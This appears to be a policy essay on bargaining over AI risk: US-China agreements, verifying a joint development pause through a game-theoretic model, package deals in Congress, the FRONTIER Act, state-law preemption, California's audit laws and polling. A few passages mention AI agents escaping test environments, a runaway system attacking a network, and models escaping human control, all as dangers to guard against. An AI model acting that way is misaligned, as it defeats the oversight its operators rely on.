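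Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but the remarks quoted by AsiaOne and Global Times don't include the phrase "minimum guardrails".

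According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, and officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

None of this slows development, which is probably why the two governments could agree on it. If a runaway Chinese system attacked an American network, China would want Washington to know that it was an accident, no matter how fast China was developing AI. But a warning reveals that something went wrong, so a government might delay it or leave out details.

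#### What rivals can safely share

Sharing safety research raises a similar question, since a method that prevents accidents may also give a rival an advantage. Brundage and Werner argue that safety and capabilities are too intertwined for countries to simply share all safety work and compete on all capabilities. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also make it more useful to an army.

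Research is safer to share when the main danger is a rival's carelessness and the knowledge would do little to improve the rival's models. Techniques for stopping AI agents from escaping a test environment fit this description, as do repairs to widely used open-source software. Brundage and Werner want the US government to pay for such repairs because they would protect every country. Tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons are harder to share safely, since a detailed test can show an attacker which skills matter. Governments could share the thresholds and the general procedure but keep the questions secret.

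### Checking that a rival has stopped

A joint pause is far more demanding than an incident channel, because either side could gain by cheating. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and what they are running. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server.

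The paper proposes these methods for enforcing export controls and suggests that the experience would help with later agreements between countries. The methods only detect violations, so someone still has to investigate and respond. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show whether it is being used to serve customers or train a forbidden model.

#### An agreement that expires

Gan works out how much monitoring a pause needs. Inspectors have some chance of finding a secret programme each month, and the programme succeeds if it catches up with the paused leader before they find it. If they find it in time, the other country restarts and both countries get the race payoff of 1.0.

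Cheating therefore brings 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it fails, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. Cheating has no advantage once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5. If the cheater needs 12 months to catch up, inspectors must find secret programmes at an average rate of 0.032 a month. If the cheater needs only six months, inspectors must work at twice that rate, which costs twice as much.

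Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause before subtracting the cost of inspections. Under Gan's assumed costs, inspections cancel that gain if the cheater needs less than 6.9 months.

The time a secret programme needs to catch up shrinks during the pause, because companies keep buying chips. A programme that starts later has more computing power, even though neither country's models have improved.

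| Month of the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Payoff from the pause, after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Racing has a value of 1.0, so both countries have reason to keep the agreement until about month 19. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause more than three times as long, from 2035 to 2040. Changing one assumption at a time moves the month-19 date a good deal.

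| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries gain from the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

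Requiring the same safety research helps the agreement last because it makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it. Limiting the growth of computing power would also help the agreement last, and if growth stopped completely, cheating would not get easier over time. But the same chips also serve customers, so this limit would give up some of the economic benefit that the pause otherwise preserves.

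#### How much the dates can tell a negotiator

Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control, so his figures in months are illustrative. He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In his simulation, if all that mattered were reaching the final system first, the follower would not succeed by cheating, because the leader would restart and still finish first.

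His standard for deterrence is also weaker than many governments would accept. With just enough inspection to make cheating not worthwhile, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, inspections would have to cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. The estimate also leaves out the drawbacks of letting foreign inspectors into sensitive data centres, which may matter more to a military than the money.

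The agreement also works only if the perceived danger is neither too low nor too high. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those from his simulation, a race that starts immediately carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating would prefer to stay paused, and a rival who knew this could cheat without fear of retaliation. Restarting becomes a believable threat only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works until month 10.4. If the simulation starts from a 25% risk at full speed, the threat is believable from the first day, but a pause prevents so much less harm that the agreement barely lasts beyond that day.

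## Bargains between people who weigh the goals differently

Political opponents within one country can write their agreement into a law that courts will enforce, which rival governments can rarely do. They also often care about different things, which makes it easier to trade. When no single measure appeals to both sides, they can make a package deal of several measures, so that each side gains more on some than it loses on others.

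Suppose a legislature is considering faster permits for data centres and compulsory outside audits of frontier AI companies. One side cares mainly about growth and the other mainly about existential risk. Each side scores the measures compared with current law, and either can block a bill. The scores are invented for this example.

| | Growth side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | +10 | −2 |
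| Compulsory audits | −3 | +8 |
| Both together | +7 | +6 |

If the two measures came up separately, the safety side would block the permits and the growth side would block the audits. Both sides gain if the measures pass together.

The two sides can make this trade only because their weights differ. If both scored permits at +10 and audits at −3, they would pass the permits and have nothing to exchange. Their scores don't need a common unit, because each side compares the package only with present law, using its own scores. The growth side's 10 could stand for billions of dollars and the safety side's 8 for hundredths of a percentage point of extinction risk, so they can make a deal without agreeing on how much money a life is worth.

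The deal depends on what each side believes. If new research convinced the safety side that extra data centres would bring dangerous models much sooner, its score for the permits might fall from −2 to −9. The package would then be worth −1 to the safety side, which would withdraw. A smaller package could still work. If the permits covered only half of the planned data centres and their scores shrank in proportion, the growth side would gain 2 and the safety side 3.5. Permits for any share of the data centres between 30% and 89% would leave both better off. But the two sides can only renegotiate before the government issues the permits, because nobody is likely to tear down a finished data centre.

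### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord uses "moral trade" to mean an exchange that people can make because their moral views differ (*Moral Trade*, 2015). In one of his examples, a person who cares most about animals gives money to fight poverty, and in return a person who cares most about poverty stops eating meat. Each gives up something they think matters less than what they get in return, so both think the world is better as a result.

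Each person has to trust that the other will keep the promise and would not have done the same thing without the deal. The second is the harder problem in AI policy. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says that disclosure and third-party audits already have support from both large AI developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If companies would accept audits anyway, the safety side should not offer permits in exchange for them. But the companies have a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike audits.

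Ord's traders disagree about values, so both can be right that they gained. The growth and safety sides also disagree about facts, so a deal between them is partly a bet that one side may lose. If audits turned out to do nothing to prevent disasters, the safety side would have lost 2 points on the permits while believing that it had gained 6 overall.

### Terms that help deals last

People who disagree about the facts can agree to a duty that applies only if a danger appears. Suppose a rule would make a company stop training for 90 days, at a cost of $2 billion, if tests showed that its model could escape human control. A sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance of this expects the rule to cost $20 million, so he can accept it. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects it to cost $800 million and may still think it worth it.

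Someone who gives more weight to economic benefit needs protection against false alarms. The FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026, shows one way to provide it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which would give companies some certainty in return for accepting the Secretary's power.

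Expiry dates let each side try a deal without committing itself permanently, but their value depends on each side's forecast. Members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to fully automate software engineering between 2027 and 2030, so for them a three-year deal that began in 2027 would cover most of the decisive period. Someone who expects AI to change the economy gradually would see the same three years as a short trial.

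Compensation can persuade people who would otherwise lose to accept a bargain. If a new data centre earned its owner $200 million and cost its neighbours $30 million in noise and higher electricity bills, the owner could pay the neighbours in full and still keep $170 million. Compensation can also be information or legal power. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would lose some power to write AI rules, but their attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and to seek federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

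Exempting small firms from a rule lowers its cost and the number of people who oppose it. The FRONTIER Act starts with companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties depend on a company's size, measured over the preceding three years.

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | a published safety framework and a yearly audit |
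| Very large | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The weakness of these exemptions is that danger may not depend on size. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model could eventually fall below the computing threshold. Trahan's office says regulators could raise the thresholds but doesn't mention a power to lower them.

Public money spreads the cost of safety work across all taxpayers, so no single industry has a strong reason to fight it. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, a draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have given $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI systems. That is about 30 cents a year per American, and a thousandth of the $100 billion a year that Jones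 considers easy to justify.

### Trading away state AI laws

The largest attempted bargain in American AI policy concerns preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. AI companies want a single national set of rules. Many people who want more safeguards prefer to keep state laws, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

Early attempts at preemption offered the safety side nothing in return. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has sought comment on a proposed policy statement under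 which federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the commission lacks that authority.

Pressure of this kind may have had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and that EPIC says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The old law was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so replacing it probably made little difference to existential risk.

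Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it died in the Senate. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in a primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

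#### Three versions of a deal

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have frozen state laws on how companies develop AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In exchange, the companies would have accepted federal audits. The terms have changed twice since then.

| Version | What states would give up | What the largest companies would accept |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | laws on the development of AI models, for three years | published safety plans and audits every six months, also for three years |
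| July bill (FRONTIER Act) | new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | published safety plans, yearly audits, continuous outside assessment and emergency orders |
| Trahan's November revision | only laws weaker than the federal one | the July duties, wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI helps to build new models |

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the June draft's freeze and audits would have expired together unless Congress renewed them. Neither side could therefore have kept its gain after the other's expired. Two software industry groups supported the draft, but several consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, objected to the freeze. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports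 that the Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the draft. Fiefia, who signed their letter, later said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The July bill narrowed the range of state laws that would be preempted, but it made the timing worse for the safety side. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, objects that preemption would take effect at once and never expire, while the market for outside verifiers would take years to develop. The safety side would give up state laws immediately and get outside verification later, if at all. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until enough licensed verifiers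 are working. ARI also says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, although the June draft included protections for them.

Trahan's office says the July clause is aimed at three state frontier safety laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Illinois would give up control over its own rules in return for federal enforcement, so the bargain's value to the state depends on whether the federal duties are at least as strong as SB 315's and whether Washington enforces them.

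#### After the midterm elections

The balance of power changed in November, when Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trahan then proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states can go further. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. Amodei also wants a federal minimum that states can exceed.

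A federal floor removes most of what companies would have gained, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules as well as the federal ones. In the invented example, this would be like the safety side keeping the audits but withdrawing most of the permits. Companies that already accept audits might not mind much, but the growth side would have little reason to vote for the package.

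If President Trump vetoes a bill, Democrats would still need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override him, assuming every Democrat votes in favour. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto as an opening for light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. The threat of a veto could bring the parties to a compromise, but it could also lead to no law at all.

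The industry's estimate of the gain from preemption is of little help in deciding what to ask for in exchange. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) claims that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA assumed and did not measure. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act's clause concerns only a few duties on the largest developers, so preempting those would bring a much smaller gain.

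A better bargain may be for Congress to turn the strictest existing state duties into a uniform national standard that preempts state law. Companies would get one rulebook, and the safety side would get strong rules everywhere. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a December panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said companies wanted a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake", and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Under this bargain, the safety side would lose the power to tighten the rules state by state, which matters more the faster AI changes. Letting the preemption expire while the federal duties stay in force would limit that loss.

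People who want strong safeguards disagree, however, about which state powers to give up in a bargain. Mowshowitz would let Congress override state rules on deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but he wants states to remain free to regulate frontier models, except on a very narrow range of duties already in federal law. Fiefia wants almost the reverse. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

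Export controls on chips might be easier to include in a deal. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Members of Congress who mainly fear China would gain a larger American lead, and people who want to slow AI development would gain time to do so with less risk of losing that lead to a rival. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, would lose sales.

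None of the three panellists was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. So far, the preemption fight has produced no federal safety duties and has probably not lowered existential risk.

### California's voluntary audits

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI systems. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes the standards as the first in the nation. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI models and systems. The state will set requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence. The bill takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

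An early version of SB 813, from 2025, was a package deal. It would have given developers who passed an independent assessment a legal defence if they were sued over harm. Safety groups would have gained inspections, and companies would have gained protection from lawsuits. That protection could have made companies much less careful, because the fear of being sued is one reason they take care.

The signed law is voluntary, so companies give up very little. They could already hire outside testers before the law passed, and the careful ones are the most likely to volunteer now. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the verifiers as "super-auditors" who can judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. AI safety groups supported the bill and tech trade associations opposed it.

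The two laws could still make audits more useful by making auditors more trustworthy. Mills reports a "trust gap" over evaluators' close ties to the AI industry and the investors and funders the two share. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Another problem, raised by Schruers, is that nobody has yet settled what an AI audit should measure. California's standards may help with both problems, and other states or Congress could later make the audits compulsory. Until then, their effect on existential risk is probably small.

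### Europe's delay and the White House Accord

The European Union made a bargain over deadlines. Its "Digital Omnibus", which took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so businesses gained 16 months for some systems and 12 for others. The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, a gain for people who worry about those harms.

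The delay to the high-risk duties probably reduced safety less than its length suggests, because the technical standards companies needed to follow were not ready. Few of these duties concern extinction. They cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, while the EU's safety duties on the most powerful general-purpose models are separate. The Omnibus therefore accepted some present-day harms to reduce others and left existential risk roughly unchanged.

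The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is much less of an exchange. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a document on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

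The companies gained a public example of self-regulation that they can cite against stricter laws, and the government gave up nothing it was planning to do. Safety advocates were not party to the accord. Several signatories had already accepted some form of outside evaluation, so Ord's question about what people would have done without the deal applies here too. The accord could lower risk if it led the less careful signatories to adopt new controls, or if journalists and investors embarrassed a company that broke its promise. But a company under commercial pressure could withdraw, as Anthropic did from its earlier pledge to pause.

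### What the public would give up

Polls can show whether voters would support such bargains, but most pollsters don't ask about tradeoffs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Hendrix. A respondent can give that answer while assuming that regulation has no downsides.

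Gallup asked a more useful question in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technological competition. In April and May 2025, Gallup interviewed about 3,100 American adults online. Respondents chose whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. These are probably the figures that 80,000 Hours cited in late 2026. The survey predates the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for a slowdown, so opinion may have changed since.

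The result shows that most people in both parties don't put speed above everything else. A legislator who votes for safety rules is therefore unlikely to lose an election just because opponents say the rules will slow AI. In an NBC exit poll this November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

But Gallup didn't ask whether respondents would accept a delay of a month or a decade, or give up $50 a year or $5,000. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so a respondent worried about stolen bank details counted the same as one who feared extinction. In terms of the invented example, the result shows that most people give safety rules a positive score even after subtracting something for the drawbacks. It does not show whether the score is 8 or 1, which a negotiator would need to know.

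A better survey would ask people about specific tradeoffs, such as whether they would accept a six-month delay in new AI medicines to cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. It could then vary the length of the delay and the size of the reduction in risk. The answers would be rough, since few people have thought about such choices, but they would at least show whether support falls quickly as the delay gets longer.

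### Should anyone bargain over extinction?

Some people think the risk of extinction should not be part of any bargain, because the victims would include foreigners, children and everyone not yet born, none of whom take part in the negotiations. Two parties can both gain from a trade that harms someone else.

The FRONTIER Act would have outside verifiers judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If they used ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all 340 million Americans would count as 34,000 expected deaths, or about $480 billion. A model expected to bring $500 billion in benefits would pass. Many people would say that no company should be allowed to take such a risk with everyone's lives, however profitable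 its product.

ARI has a narrower objection, that the bill initially lets the company decide whether to release a risky model, though the company has a strong incentive to release it. A fixed limit on risk, like those for aircraft, would remove some of this discretion, but nobody can yet measure an AI model's risk precisely enough to apply one.

Another objection is that bargaining rewards people for blocking safety measures. Once companies learn they can get faster permits in return for audits, they have a reason to oppose audits they would otherwise have accepted. Some people also think no available concession would be enough. According to Mills, Kokotajlo does not believe companies can scale AI safely. Someone with that view would score almost any measure that speeds up frontier development far below −9.

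The main reply is that refusing a deal leaves the existing risk in place. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, audits would cut it by one percentage point, and faster permits would add 0.2 points. The package would lower the risk to 9.2%. Refusing it because no extinction risk is acceptable would leave the risk at 10%. The package would also make people outside the negotiations safer.

The original objection still applies to any package that raises the total risk in return for money. The safety side can refuse all such packages and still negotiate over how much growth to give up, which measures to use and who pays.

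The reply is also weaker if accepting a modest deal prevents a better one. Suppose refusing the package left some chance of a stronger law that would cut the risk by three points, and accepting it ruled that law out. Ignoring the danger during the wait, refusing would be better if the chance of the stronger law were above about 27%. Permanent preemption could rule out stronger laws, because it would stop states from acting even if Congress never did. A federal floor or an expiry date would leave stronger laws possible, so the safety side would risk much less by accepting a weaker law on those terms.
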